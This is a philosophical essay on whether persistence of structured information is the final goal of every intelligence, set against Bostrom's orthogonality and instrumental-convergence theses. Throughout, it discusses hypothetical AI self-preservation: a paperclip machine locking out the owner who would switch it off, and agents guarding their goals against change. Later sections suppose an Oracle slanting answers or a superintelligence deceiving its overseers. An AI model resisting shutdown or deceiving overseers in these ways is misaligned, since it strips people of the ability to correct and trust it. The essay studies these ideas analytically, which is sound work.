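# Is preserving structured information the final goal of every intelligence, or one goal among many?

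## The claim, and the terms needed to judge it

Philosophers, biologists and AI researchers disagree about how much the goals of different agents can differ. Some think that every living or intelligent thing, whatever it seems to pursue, ultimately pursues its own survival or the survival of some organised pattern, such as its genes or its knowledge. Others think that an intelligence could have almost any goal, and that survival is usually just a means to that goal.

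The stock example comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2003 paper *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He imagined a superintelligence (an intellect far better than the best human brains in practically every field) whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and which resists any attempt to change that goal. Suppose its owners have all the paperclips they need, and when one of them goes to switch it off, the machine locks the door. One side in the dispute says the machine protects itself because its goal is to make paperclips and it cannot make any without power. The other side says survival was the real goal all along, and making paperclips was just how this particular machine went about surviving.

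Both explanations fit the locked door, so watching the machine defend itself won't show which is correct. The argument also needs separate terms for several things that people conflate in ordinary speech.

### Intelligence, final goals and instrumental goals

In this debate, intelligence means skill in reaching goals, whatever they are. The physicist Max Tegmark, in *Life 3.0*, defines it as the "ability to accomplish complex goals". Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, uses the word to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". Someone can have this skill and still have very strange preferences. Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man who cares about future pain in the normal way except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. He would choose great suffering on a Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day.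 Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no side on that, because the man could still be a superb planner and so count as intelligent in this sense. A richer definition could exclude anyone with foolish ends, but the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky replies in *Orthogonality Thesis*, an article on the AI reference site Arbital, that a new definition would leave the paperclip machine exactly as powerful as before.

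A *final goal*, which many sources call a "terminal goal", is something an agent wants for its own sake. An *instrumental goal* is something an agent wants only because it helps the agent get something else it wants. Bostrom's example is filing a tax return. People with very different aims all do it because trouble with the tax office would interfere with most of those aims, but we wouldn't normally say that humans have a drive to file tax returns. "Wanting" need not involve feeling. A machine wants paperclips if it estimates how many paperclips each possible action would lead to and chooses the action with the highest estimate.

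The same thing can be both a final and an instrumental goal. Most people seem to want to live for the sake of living, and also so that they can do things like raise their children or finish their novels. Bostrom accepts this about humans but thinks designers could build a machine that places no final value on its own survival. He thinks such a machine would still, under a fairly wide range of conditions, protect itself for the sake of its other goals.

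To judge the claim, we need to know how much of an agent's self-protection its other goals can explain. An agent's *excess sacrifice* is how much of its other goals it gives up to continue, beyond what continuing contributes to those goals. Suppose the paperclip machine will make 1,000 more paperclips if it stays on, and a replacement will make 900 if the owners switch it off. A machine that cares only about paperclips will then sacrifice up to 100 of them to stay on. If it sacrifices 250, the excess sacrifice is 150, and either the machine has miscounted or it wants something besides paperclips. Even if it wants survival for its own sake, survival might be only one of its final goals. A machine whose only final goal was survival would give up every paperclip it could ever make to run for another hour.

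### The two meanings of "ultimate"

The word "ultimate" causes a good deal of confusion in this debate. In everyday English, an ultimate goal is a final goal, what a person wants in the end. In biology, the word comes from Ernst Mayr's distinction between two ways of explaining why an organism is as it is. A *proximate explanation* gives the mechanism that produces a behaviour now, while an *ultimate explanation* gives the evolutionary reason why that mechanism exists.

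The evolutionary reason is most often *selection*, in which variants that last or copy themselves better become more common, whether or not anything intends it. *Students' "teleological misconceptions" in evolution education* (Kampourakis, 2020) gives the example of green and brown beetles in a mostly brown habitat. Birds eat the green ones, the brown ones breed, and after some generations every beetle is brown. The advantage of concealment explains the colour, even if no beetle wanted to be brown.

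The two senses of "ultimate" are easier to confuse when the subject is behaviour. *Ultimate and proximate explanations of strong reciprocity* (Vromen, 2017) discusses an experiment in which Fehr and Gächter let players in a game of shared contributions pay to punish those who had contributed nothing. About 84 per cent of the players did so at least once, although punishing brought them no material benefit. A proximate explanation describes their motive and the brain activity that goes with it. An ultimate explanation describes how genetic and cultural evolution could have favoured people with such a motive. Whatever the punisher wants, including an ultimate goal in the everyday sense, is part of the motive and so belongs to the proximate explanation in Mayr's distinction.

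Published work can shift from one sense of "goal" to the other. *Psychometric Analysis of a Postulated Set of Evolved Human Motives*, which sorts what people pursue into 15 kinds of end-state, introduces reproduction and survival as "evolutionarily ultimate end-states" and two sentences later calls them "ultimate goals". The change of noun may not matter to that study, but it matters here because it turns a fact about why people have their motives into a claim about what they want.

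Biologists disagree about what "ultimate" means in their own field. *More on how and why*, a reply to a set of commentaries, reports that one pair of commentators takes ultimate causation to be about function, while another reads Mayr as talking about history. It also describes a dispute over whether traits that spread by chance have ultimate explanations at all. The reply favors dropping Mayr's terminology. It is safer here to follow Vromen, who would keep "proximate" and "ultimate" but use them only for kinds of explanation, with other terms for kinds of cause.

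A final cause need not be a final goal. When asked why we have a heart, most people answer "in order to pump blood", which Kampourakis, following an old tradition, classes as an explanation by a *final cause*. But a heart has no wants, so pumping blood is not its final goal. Kampourakis also says that an artefact has whatever function its maker intended. By that rule, the paperclip machine's function is to make paperclips, but that doesn't settle what the machine itself wants.

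### What is supposed to persist

Some writers who trace every goal back to survival mean the survival of structured information, not only of a body. *Structured information* means organised patterns such as genes, knowledge or designs, as opposed to random data. A page of a repair manual and a page of random letters may take up the same space on a disk, but only the manual would help someone mend a pump. How to measure this difference exactly is disputed. Tegmark's description of life shows why information is relevant to survival. He describes life as a process that can retain its complexity and replicate, and says that it replicates the information specifying how atoms are arranged, while the atoms themselves are replaced.

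The *persistence thesis* is the claim that the final goal of every intelligent agent is, or will become, the persistence of structured information. In its most common version, the goal is the agent's own survival. But structured information can persist even when the agent doesn't survive, as software shows. If the paperclip machine can copy itself to another factory before its owner arrives, it has much less reason to lock the door. Bostrom remarks that for agents that can switch bodies or make exact duplicates of themselves, preserving a particular physical object need not matter much, even as a means to other goals.

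*Goal preservation*, which Bostrom calls "goal-content integrity", matters more. It means that an agent keeps its present final goal from being changed. The machine's owners might let it choose between being reprogrammed to make staples and being scrapped and replaced by an equally good paperclip maker. The two explanations of the locked door now predict different choices. The machine should choose to be scrapped if its final goal is to make paperclips, and to be reprogrammed if its final goal is to keep running.

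A defender of the wider thesis can reply that the goal of making paperclips is itself a pattern, and that the machine preserves it by accepting the scrapyard. Whether this reply succeeds depends on which pattern the thesis is about, and on whether the defender named that pattern before or after learning what the machine chose.

### Four meanings of "convergent"

People on both sides say that the goals of intelligent agents "converge" on survival. They may mean any of four things.

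1. Every agent already has persistence as its final goal. This is true if, for every agent there is or could be, all its other goals turn out to be means to persistence.
2. Agents would adopt persistence as a final goal on reflection. This is true if an agent that understood itself and its situation well enough would drop whatever final goal it started with and take up persistence in its place.
3. Most agents need persistence as a means. This is true if, across a wide range of final goals and situations, an agent gets more of what it wants by staying in operation.
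4. Competition leaves only agents that have persistence as a final goal. This is true if such agents outlast or outbreed all the others, including those that protect themselves only as a means, and if the competition runs long enough to finish the job.

The persistence thesis requires the first, the second or the fourth of these. The claim that most agents need persistence as a means doesn't directly support it, because that claim assumes they have other final goals for persistence to serve. This is easy to miss because a machine that locks its door to protect its paperclips looks as if survival is its final goal.

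Bostrom calls the general form of the claim about means *instrumental convergence*. It holds that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue some of the same means, such as staying in operation, keeping their goals, and acquiring resources. His *orthogonality thesis* holds that an agent, however intelligent or unintelligent, could in principle have "more or less any final goal". The two theses are compatible because orthogonality concerns final goals and instrumental convergence concerns means.

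Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is a claim about which agents are possible. As Yudkowsky explains, it requires only that at least one possible agent have a given goal, so particular designs may still be unable to hold particular goals. He separates a weak form, on which a paperclip maximiser is possible, from a strong form, on which it need not be twisted, inefficient or blind to its own nature to keep wanting paperclips. Either form contradicts the idea that every possible agent already aims at persistence, because a single exception would refute that idea. The strong form also counts against the idea that reflection would lead every agent to adopt that aim. The thesis would still hold if competitors quickly eliminated any paperclip maximiser, because it doesn't imply that such an agent would survive.

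Yudkowsky calls views of the opposite kind "inevitabilist", and he rejects two examples of them. In the first, any AI, however people build it, comes to pursue only "its own survival as a final end". In the other, which has the form of convergence on reflection but a kinder outcome, a machine built to make paperclips thinks the goal over, finds it stupid, and comes to value all sapient life instead.

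The philosopher Nick Land defends a view close to the persistence thesis. Malcolm Pollack's *Of Machines and Monkeys* quotes him as saying that "Omohundro drives exhaust the domain of real purposes". These drives are named after Steve Omohundro, who argued that advanced AI systems would show certain tendencies unless someone explicitly counteracted them. Land counts self-preservation among them, along with efficiency, resource acquisition and creativity. He therefore supports the thesis in holding that means are the only real ends, but it is less clear that he would put survival first among them.

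Yudkowsky's article also defines a more modest claim, *pragmatic inevitability*: there is some goal such that almost every method humans could feasibly use to develop an AI yields an agent that behaves as if it pursued that goal, perhaps among others. If that goal is persistence, the claim is about what training methods tend to produce. It could be true even if the orthogonality thesis is true, and it would leave persistence as one goal among several.

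Some who reject inevitability also think the opposite view is uncertain. In a comment beneath the article, the AI researcher Paul Christiano objects to Yudkowsky's near-certainty about orthogonality, at least if the thesis means that an agent with any goal can be about as *efficient* as its rivals. He lists several ways it might fail, one being that systems which simply want to reproduce and expand their influence have a fundamental advantage, though he doesn't forecast that they do. Such an advantage would support the claim about competition, and so the "will become" version of the persistence thesis, even if the "is" version were false.

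## The case that every goal serves persistence

The case for the persistence thesis begins with living things. Every organism alive today descends from ancestors that all lived long enough to reproduce, and much of what it does helped them do so. Three recent writers start from this fact, but they disagree about what lasts and about whether machines are in the same position.

### Life as the keeping of information

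In the *AI Alignment Open Thread August 2019*, an online discussion about how to give AI systems the goals their makers intend, one commenter wrote that the telos, or purpose, of life is "to collect and preserve information". The commenter argued that this is an inherent goal because it is the defining behaviour of a living system.

Life must have begun with some medium that stored information and made copies of itself. Copying preserved the information, and evolution collected more of it. If a mutation helps an organism live in the cold, for example, selection adds information about cold places to the survivors' genes, though no organism set out to learn it. The commenter therefore calls the preserving active and the collecting passive. Living things have since added other ways to gather and store information, including brains, immune systems and gut microbes. An immune system that remembers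 a virus does the same sort of job as genes, but much faster.

Preserving structured information runs against the general tendency of order to decay. The commenter compares living systems to vortices that form as the universe flows from low entropy (roughly, order) to high entropy, and hopes that a large enough vortex might slow the flow enough to keep the universe from ever quite reaching equilibrium. The rest of the argument doesn't depend on this hope, which is doubtful physics. Organisms keep their own order by passing disorder to their surroundings, and a larger vortex might well speed the flow up.

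A more serious difficulty is that organisms that supposedly share a goal often eat each other. The commenter attributes this to a flaw in evolution. Different creatures hold different information about how to survive and have few ways to share it, so they have little basis for an alliance. The board game Risk illustrates what they would gain from one. A player who holds North America should also take Venezuela, Iceland and Kamchatka, because this adds territory while the number of places to defend stays at three. An organism should likewise want a large ordered interior and a small boundary with the disorder outside, and in real life joining with neighbours takes fewer resources than conquering them. On this account, humans haven't formed such an alliance because our flawed intelligence makes it hard to see that our base goals already agree.

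Two agents can have the same kind of goal and still conflict. Two people who want the last seat on a flight compete because each wants it for themselves. Similarly, if each organism aims to preserve its own information, a fox that eats a rabbit has made no mistake, even if the two could have pooled everything they know. Conflict is a mistake only if every organism aims to preserve information no matter who holds it, and natural selection gives no obvious reason to expect that goal.

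The goal also needs a measure of which information matters, and the commenter proposes that information is more valuable the more it helps with collecting and preserving information. A high-definition box set of the sitcom *Happy Days* may contain more bits than a flash drive with all of Wikipedia on it, but by this measure a person with the flash drive is doing better at life than one with the box set. Collecting information is also risky because it means meeting the unknown, so an agent has to decide how much of what it already has to risk in order to learn more. The commenter thinks conservatism and liberalism, in the most general sense of those words, are the two sides of this choice.

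The commenter also likes that collecting and preserving information is both an instrumental and an inherent goal, and so should lead to a very general form of intelligence. That may be true, but if knowledge is useful for other goals too, we can infer as little about an organism's final goal from watching it gather knowledge as we could about the paperclip machine's from the locked door.

Finally, the commenter suggests that giving an AI this goal might completely solve the alignment problem, the problem of getting an AI's goals to match those of people, and would like to be able to prove it. The reasoning seems to be that people and the AI would share a base goal, and that an AI clever enough to see this would prefer an alliance to a war. This argument again requires the impartial version of the goal. It also requires the AI to value living people above a very good record of them, and the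 commenter gives no reason why it would.

### Survival before everything else

Jamie Freestone's *There is only one goal or drive* argues from survival rather than from information. Freestone considers an AI that manages someone's schedule. On Bostrom's account, it would resist being switched off so that it could keep managing the schedule. Freestone agrees that a competent AI will protect itself, and he thinks researchers are right to worry about this, but he says they have the means and the end reversed. He argues that self-perpetuation is the final goal and that managing the schedule is one of many things an agent may do along the way. Those that don't help the agent last tend to disappear.

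His main illustration is the Hawaiian bobtail squid. The squid is active at night, and on a clear night a predator below would see it as a dark shape against the starlit surface. It hides with a light organ full of glowing bacteria, *Aliivibrio fischeri*, whose light matches the brightness of the sky. In return the bacteria get sugar. They should glow only inside the squid, since in open water, according to Freestone, the light would expose them to predators. A bacterium is a single cell with no nervous system, but it can detect when it is inside the squid through a process biologists call quorum sensing. Each cell constantly releases a small amount of a signalling molecule, which drifts away in open water but builds up in the crowded light organ. Above a certain concentration, the molecule triggers a detector inside each cell, which turns on the gene for producing light.

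Freestone argues that the signalling, the detector and the glow exist because they kept the bacteria fed and got their genes copied, even if it is natural to say that the bacterium's goal is to find out whether it has company. He thinks it would be backward to treat survival as a by-product of the glow. He adds that none of this is deliberate. The squid doesn't know what the bacteria are doing, and natural selection involves no foresight.

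So far this is ordinary biology, an ultimate explanation in Mayr's sense that would be just as true of a bacterium with no goals. To get from the squid to a claim about purposes, Freestone adds that an agent can pursue a goal only while it exists, and that continuing to exist takes work in a world where order decays. Survival, however, doesn't depend on having any other goal. He writes that the paperclip maximiser "had better put self-preservation before paperclips", and that it will make paperclips only if making them somehow boosts its own survival.

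Even if we set aside the objection that a precondition isn't a purpose, the argument requires the machine to survive only until it has made its paperclips. Similarly, a Pacific salmon that dies after spawning has survived long enough to reproduce. In a footnote, Freestone replies to cases like the salmon that the body perpetuates itself within a lifetime, but in the long run the genes do. The salmon's genes do survive, so this reply saves the principle, but it moves the goal from the agent to something the agent carries, and the paperclip machine has no obvious counterpart to genes.

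He also admits that the underlying principle, that things that fail to perpetuate themselves tend to fade away, is tautological, though he remarks that it is at least hard to deny. Because it is a tautology, we can't use it to predict what a particular agent will do unless we also know that the agent comes from a long process that removed the alternatives. Organisms do come from such a process, but a newly built machine may not, and it could make paperclips for a week and then cease to exist.

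Freestone more or less grants this in a list of exceptions. Predators often eat so much of their prey that their own numbers crash. A new strain of parasite can be so virulent that it dies out with its host. Almost every species that ever lived is extinct, and humans have built weapons that would destroy whoever used them. An artificial general intelligence (AGI, a machine with at least the range of human abilities) might similarly gain immense power, kill everyone while making paperclips, and then shut down because nobody was left to run the power plants. He says this machine has no drive to keep existing, which is hard to reconcile with his claim that a machine will make paperclips only if they help it survive.

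The two can be reconciled if Freestone is describing which agents last, not which agents can exist. In a footnote that supports this reading, he writes that an AI that preserves itself still won't have a goal in the metaphysical sense, but that conditions "will have filtered out the AI agents that don't do this". This is the claim about competition, which is weaker than the claim that every agent already has persistence as its final goal.

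Freestone thinks that, strictly speaking, nothing has goals. If a person imagines a future plan and carries it out, the future state can't be what causes the action, since that would be backward causation. He doesn't think the person's representation of the future state solves the problem, because the state doesn't exist and he can't see what would connect the representation to it. He calls the aims we see in animals pseudo-goals, and says that if anything deserves to be called a goal, it is self-perpetuation. This falls short of saying that every agent wants to last, because on his strict view even self-perpetuation isn't a goal.

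One reader of the essay objected that it had left out the mechanism by which an intelligence perpetuates itself. Human genes spread through sex, yet many people want sex without children, so an intelligence can evidently pursue the means without wanting the end. The reader argued that an AI would perpetuate itself chiefly by satisfying its developers, who would then upgrade it and give it more computing power, so it could easily end up with the goal of satisfying developers and no interest in upgrades. Freestone replied that he was still uncertain how future AIs would reproduce, and that humans would start to disappear if a large enough proportion of people separated sex from reproduction. The reader could accept both points and keep the objection, because people who want sex without children still want that, even though they may leave fewer descendants.

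### How survival could get inside an agent

Francis Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, offers something Freestone lacks, an account of how the demands of survival turn into the preferences of a particular animal. He defines a value as a systematic preference, a criterion by which an agent consistently picks some options over others. A thirsty animal, for example, will travel a long way to a water hole, and a plant in dry soil sends its roots deeper. Balls and rivers have no values, because a billiard ball goes wherever something pushes it and a river that dries up does nothing to find more water.

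Heylighen traces the difference to *autopoiesis*, or self-production. A living cell continually rebuilds its own proteins and membranes, and dies if it stops. To keep going, it has to take in food and energy and get rid of waste. A flame or a hurricane also depends on a constant flow of matter and energy, but an external force drives it, whereas evolution has given organisms an internal drive to maintain, repair and reproduce themselves. Good and bad first arise with organisms, because things can help or threaten an organism's self-production. These things matter to the organism because its self-production is *precarious*, meaning that a shortage or an accident can easily end it.

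Organisms act on this difference through what the psychologist Donald Campbell called *vicarious selectors*. Suppose some of the berries in a wood are poisonous. Natural selection can weed out the animals that eat them by killing them, generation after generation. An animal that finds the berries bitter spits them out and survives. Campbell called selectors like taste vicarious because they stand in for natural selection, in this case by rejecting the berry before it can kill the animal.

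Heylighen finds such selectors at every level of life. A cell's membrane lets food in and keeps toxins out. A swimming bacterium changes direction when it senses food getting scarcer or poison more concentrated. Pain makes an animal pull back from a thorn, and an animal with a better brain sees the thorn bush, imagines the pain and walks round it. In humans, feelings, beliefs and social norms similarly guide responses to distant dangers and opportunities. None of these selectors is perfect, since a sweet fruit can be poisonous. But selection eliminates organisms whose selectors systematically mislead them, and over time it has added many layers of selectors that correct one another.

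Heylighen accepts that humans set goals for themselves based on their own values, an ability he calls *autotely*. But he thinks that much of our sense of beauty, safety and fairness comes from instincts so old that we can't fully explain where we got it, and that a goal someone chooses gives definite form to a drive that was already there. This is the persistence thesis's best answer to the objection that people plainly care about things other than survival, such as music or fairness. A composer who has never thought about fitness may still be relying on traits that evolved to promote it.

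His account also complicates the thesis. Heylighen says that the selectors never combine into a single score. They work side by side on different problems and over different lengths of time, and when they conflict in a human brain, he compares this to a discussion among stakeholders. An animal with such selectors might dislike bitterness, fear heights and be fond of its young, and these preferences might together keep its line going without the animal also wanting to survive. Heylighen would say that the whole system aims at fitness, but the animal itself may not.

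Heylighen sees large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, as a different case. They produce answers rather than their own parts, and their goals come from the people who type in the questions. If the electricity failed, he says, a model would stop without trying to restore it. The data centre's staff and hardware manage the energy supply, which plays no role in the model's decisions.

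Heylighen accepts that something like selection has shaped language models. Training strengthens the responses that people approve of and weakens the others, which he regards as a faster version of evolution's trial and error. But users and developers do the selecting, and they select for usefulness. He thinks competition for resources made organisms selfish and fond of dominance, and that a process that rewards models for pleasing people should produce the opposite. He expects language models to flatter users, and worries that this will reinforce the delusions of vulnerable people, but he doesn't expect the models to seek power.

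The weak point of this argument is that a language model might acquire a preference for survival without having a metabolism. Heylighen says that these models absorb human values from human writing, and humans value survival a good deal. He replies in effect that such values are only "acquired preferences", which come from outside and operate when the context calls for them, without any bodily drive to sustain them. That may be right, but he reports no experiment testing how firmly a model holds an acquired preference. A model could also protect itself in order to finish its user's task. Heylighen rejects this on the separate ground that the consequences of every action can't be computed. His exemption also covers only AI as people build it now. If a machine had to find its own electricity and repair its own parts, and machines that did so badly were eliminated, his account of organisms would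 seem to apply to it.

### Spinoza's version

The idea that things strive to continue is much older than the theory of evolution. In Part III of his *Ethics* (1677), the Dutch philosopher Baruch Spinoza argues that a thing can be destroyed only by something outside it. From this he concludes that each thing, so far as it depends on itself, strives to persevere in its being. He calls this striving *conatus* and identifies it with the thing's actual essence. Applying this to human desire, he concludes that we judge something good because we strive for it, rather than the other way around.

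Spinoza's claim that everything strives to persist is stronger than any that modern biology supports. Evolutionary theory allows for an organism with no tendency to preserve itself, though it would leave few descendants. Spinoza thinks such an organism is impossible because striving to persist is part of being a thing at all, so his doctrine covers stones as well as animals. It also depends on his premise that nothing destroys itself from within. A candle that burns itself out looks like a counterexample, unless the flame counts as external to the wax.

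### The whole argument, and where its holders part

If we take the best from each of the modern writers, the argument goes like this:

1. Organised things decay unless something keeps working to maintain them.
2. Living things do this work. They rebuild their own parts and copy the information needed to make more of their kind.
3. Lineages that did it badly have died out, so the abilities and preferences of the remaining ones exist because they helped the organisms, or their genes, to continue.
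4. An agent has to persist in order to pursue any other goal, but it can persist without having any other goal.
5. If everything else an agent does depends on one activity, and exists because it serves that activity, then that activity is the agent's final goal.
6. Machines decay too, and in the long run the same filtering applies to them.

Therefore the final goal of every agent that lasts, living or artificial, is to persist, and its other goals are means to this one.

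The first three premises are fairly secure for organisms, though biologists would want the third to make an exception for traits that spread by chance. The fifth is the step from what an agent depends on, and where it came from, to what it wants. None of these writers defends it at length. In the *AI Alignment Open Thread August 2019*, it appears only as the word "so" between "defining behavior" and "inherent goal". Freestone relies on it but then partly withdraws it by saying that there are no real goals. Heylighen gives it the most support, because vicarious selectors at least show how the demands of survival could become preferences inside the organism.

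The three also disagree about what persists. For the 2019 commenter it is information, apparently regardless of who holds it. For Freestone it is the body in the short run and the genes in the long run, and he recommends recent books that explain evolution in terms of energy rather than information. For Heylighen it is the self-producing organism and its offspring. A scholar might have no children, ruin her health, and leave behind a library that people use for a thousand years. She would have done extremely well by the commenter's standard but mostly failed by the other two.

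These writers disagree about whether and how the principle applies to machines. The commenter asks what would happen if someone *gave* an AI the goal of collecting and preserving information, which suggests that an AI wouldn't have that goal otherwise. Heylighen says that present language models lack any drive to maintain themselves. Only Freestone expects the principle to apply to machines without anyone intending it, and even he doubts that current AIs have anything close to goals. He and his reader also disagree about what persistence would mean for a machine. Freestone lists upgrades, along with deletion, among the ways an AI disappears, while the reader took upgrades to be the main way an AI would perpetuate itself.

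## The case that an intelligence can hold any final goal

Bostrom agrees with Freestone and Heylighen about much of what evolution does to living things. He writes that it would not be surprising if an intelligent alien cared about food, air, injury, predators or its young, since it too would have evolved. But an artificial mind does not share that history and need not care about any of these things. Its only final goal could be to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or to calculate the decimals of pi forever.

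### Bostrom's argument and its limits

To plan, an agent predicts the outcome of each course of action and looks for the one with the best outcome by some standard. Predicting and searching are the parts that take intelligence, and an agent can do both with any standard. So Bostrom pictures a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, where more or less every point represents a possible agent.

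Nick Bostrom thinks people resist this idea because the only minds they know well are human. Even people who seem utterly different, such as the political philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill, have brains so similar that we might not be able to tell them apart. He also borrows an example from Yudkowsky about old science-fiction magazine covers that show a bug-eyed monster carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artist found the woman attractive and probably never considered whether a giant bug would. Someone who loves life may likewise assume that any clever enough machine would love it too. These examples give good reason to distrust that intuition, but they don't show that a mind whose final goal is counting sand could exist.

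The words "more or less" in Bostrom's thesis allow for some exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory to hold a very complicated goal. An agent can be said to have a goal only if the goal is connected to its decisions, and making that connection may take some intelligence. A machine that urgently wanted to be stupid might not remain intelligent for long. None of these exceptions rules out goals involving sand, pi or paperclips. Bostrom adds in a footnote that his thesis is about what is logically possible, and that giving a superintelligence the goal we want could still be hard in practice.

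One objection is that intelligence brings beliefs, and that some beliefs motivate whoever holds them. David Hume held that no belief can move anyone to act without an accompanying desire. If he was right, the objection fails. Bostrom doesn't want to depend on Hume, so he offers two other replies. A strong enough standing desire might override whatever the belief recommends, or an agent might be extremely intelligent and never acquire the belief. The second reply doesn't work against the persistence thesis, because any good planner will soon notice that it can't do much after it has ceased to exist. But the planner has learned only that survival is useful for its goals. An agent whose final goal is to count sand would have a reason to survive in order to count it, and would need a further reason to value survival once no sand was left.

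Bostrom treats self-preservation as a means, valuable to an agent only to the extent that surviving lets it further its goal. Researchers have since tried to prove how many goals give an agent this reason to survive, but the orthogonality thesis would be true even if very few did.

### What a denier has to claim

Stuart Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends a narrower thesis than Bostrom's because he thinks the original is false when taken literally. Besides the machine that wants to be stupid, he rules out any agent whose goal would take five planets' worth of material to write down, or twenty years to check each time. He claims only that "high-intelligence agents can exist having more or less any final goals", provided the goals are of feasible complexity and don't refer to the agent's own intelligence. Making paperclips and preserving information meet both conditions.

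Armstrong begins with agents that nobody could build. AIXI, a mathematical ideal due to Marcus Hutter, is the best possible agent at collecting reward, whatever the reward is for. In an earlier draft, posted online as *General purpose intelligence*, Armstrong wrote that AIXI could maximise any utility function (a rule that gives every outcome a score). A reader pointed out that AIXI can maximise only a signal that arrives through its senses, so an AIXI rewarded for paperclips is pursuing the reward, not the paperclips. The published version therefore describes pairing a measurable goal with a reward signal.

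AIXI is also incomputable, so it couldn't exist in our universe. Armstrong gets round this by imagining an AIXI-like agent that has to design a machine that *could* exist here and would achieve the agent's goal. If the agent can succeed, such a machine is possible even though its designer isn't. This only helps someone who already expects the agent to succeed, but it does show how much anyone who denies the thesis must claim. They must hold that for some goal, a designer with unlimited intelligence, time and resources would fail to produce an efficient machine that had it. They must also hold that a human society with a million years and every incentive to build one would fail, that any alien society would fail too, and that no training or evolutionary pressure could ever produce one. If we count a whole society as a single agent, they must hold that it couldn't achieve the goal by its own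 efforts either.

Anyone who applies the persistence thesis to every possible agent has to make all these claims about *every* goal except persistence. Armstrong calls such claims extraordinarily strong. He also says that they all follow from the first, that no efficient machine with the goal can exist, so they don't count as separate evidence against the denier. The point about society is weaker than it looks. If a powerful being threatened to destroy us unless we made paperclips, we would make a great many, but a believer in the persistence thesis would say we were doing it to survive.

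Armstrong answers this reply more directly when he discusses machines that people might build. He points out that human beings already include religious saints, serial killers, foot-fetishists and conceptual artists, and that if we can build human-level AI, we could presumably build one with any goal that some human has had. To extend the range of goals further, he imagines a mind that values nothing above its own survival, running on the same machine as a simple routine that counts paperclips and erases the mind if the count is too low. The mind is as intelligent as before, but to survive it must now put all its intelligence into making paperclips.

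Armstrong's informal test for a goal is whether an agent reaches similar outcomes from very different starting points. By that test, the combined machine has the goal of making paperclips, even though the clever part of it cares only about survival and wants paperclips only as a means. The difference would show if the machine could increase the number of paperclips by letting someone melt it down for wire. A true paperclip maximiser would agree, but the threatened mind wouldn't, because a threat of erasure can't persuade anyone to accept erasure. Armstrong adds that a mind at all like ours would soon adopt its captor's goals, as hostages sometimes do, and then it might agree.

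### Would a superintelligence come round to one goal?

Armstrong thinks his thesis is most vulnerable in the case of superhuman machines, since whatever process produces them might fail to reach some goals. He distinguishes two such possibilities, Incompleteness and Convergence. Incompleteness means that there are large categories of goals that no human-designed superintelligence could have. Convergence means that all such superintelligences end up with one of a small set of goals. Incompleteness would be enough to refute his thesis. The persistence thesis is the most extreme form of Convergence, in which the set contains only one goal.

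Armstrong argues against Convergence on the grounds that designers would be working to prevent it. If they want paperclips and suspect that clever machines drift towards another goal, they will try everything they know to stop that happening. Convergence requires all their methods to fail, and every failure to produce the same goal. But a machine that doesn't end up with the goal its makers intended could as easily have acquired one of thousands of others by accident. Armstrong quotes an online commentator who asked how good a chess computer would have to be before it started feeding the hungry. We could also ask how good it would have to be before it started losing games in order to stay switched on.

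One reader of the draft objected that an agent might need philosophical ability to improve itself beyond a certain point, and that this ability might lead every agent to the same goal, since philosophers dislike anything arbitrary. Agents would then adopt persistence on reflection if it looked like the least arbitrary goal. Another reader replied that avoiding arbitrary *beliefs* helps an agent with any goal, whereas giving up an arbitrary goal doesn't help the agent achieve that goal. The reply seems right for an agent with a definite goal, but less clearly so for creatures like us, who often don't know what we want and may have to philosophise to find out. Armstrong conceded that he couldn't rule out the first reader's suggestion, but said his purpose was to show that it was very unlikely.

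His other main argument concerns Oracles, which are superintelligences that accurately answer questions about the world, such as what would happen if we adopted some policy. Suppose we connect an Oracle to a human-level AI whose goal is to make paperclips. The AI lists the things it could do, asks the Oracle where each would lead, and does whatever yields the most paperclips. Together they form a superintelligence with that goal, so anyone who thinks such a superintelligence is impossible must think Oracles are impossible too.

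The argument depends on the Oracle answering accurately. If the persistence thesis is true, the Oracle has a goal of its own and may slant its answers to stay in operation. Armstrong considers a similar case, in which a large committee of human-level AIs checks everything a superintelligence does. Anyone who denies that an intelligence can hold any final goal must then say that the superintelligence could deceive the committee, however careful the committee was. Armstrong admits that a vastly superhuman machine might do this.

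He doesn't claim to have proved even his restricted thesis for machines that we could actually build, only to have raised its likelihood. For these machines, he defends the weaker claim that high intelligence puts "extremely little constraint" on an agent's final goals.

### Paperclips with and without pay

Armstrong's threatened society could be good at making paperclips without wanting them for their own sake. Yudkowsky tries to close this gap in his Arbital article. He imagines aliens credibly offering us a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip we make. We would have no special trouble working out how to make a lot of them. We would estimate how many paperclips each plan would yield and look for plans with high yields. We would still grow and eat food, because we couldn't make paperclips if we starved, and we might do some scientific research.

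Suppose aliens pay someone to make paperclips. She has to know how many paperclips a given factory would produce, that more paperclips mean more money, and what she wants the money for. Only the first requires knowledge of wire, machines and factories. Another mind could make the same estimates but choose whichever plan produced the most paperclips simply because it wanted paperclips. It would know as much about wire as she does and would choose the same factory. The two would behave differently only when the aliens stopped paying, or when she took a day off to spend her earnings.

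This leads to Yudkowsky's strong form of the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent pursuing a goal faces no difficulty beyond that of the goal itself. No alien could pay us enough to make the number of apples on a table both even and odd, because that is impossible. But if we could achieve a goal for pay, an agent could exist that pursued it for nothing and did at least as well. Yudkowsky treats this claim as falsifiable. It would be false if, for example, the unpaid agent needed a blind spot about how pointless paperclips are, and the blind spot made it less intelligent than a paid one.

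*Orthogonality* (If Anyone Builds It), a page that accompanies Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book about superintelligence, explains why an intelligence should be able to pursue a pointless goal while seeing that it is pointless. A man who has to sell tiny titanium cubes to feed his family knows they are boring, but he doesn't stop unless he finds something less boring that pays as well. Similarly, a machine that acts only on its estimate of how many cubes will result could correctly think that cubes are pointless without acting any differently.

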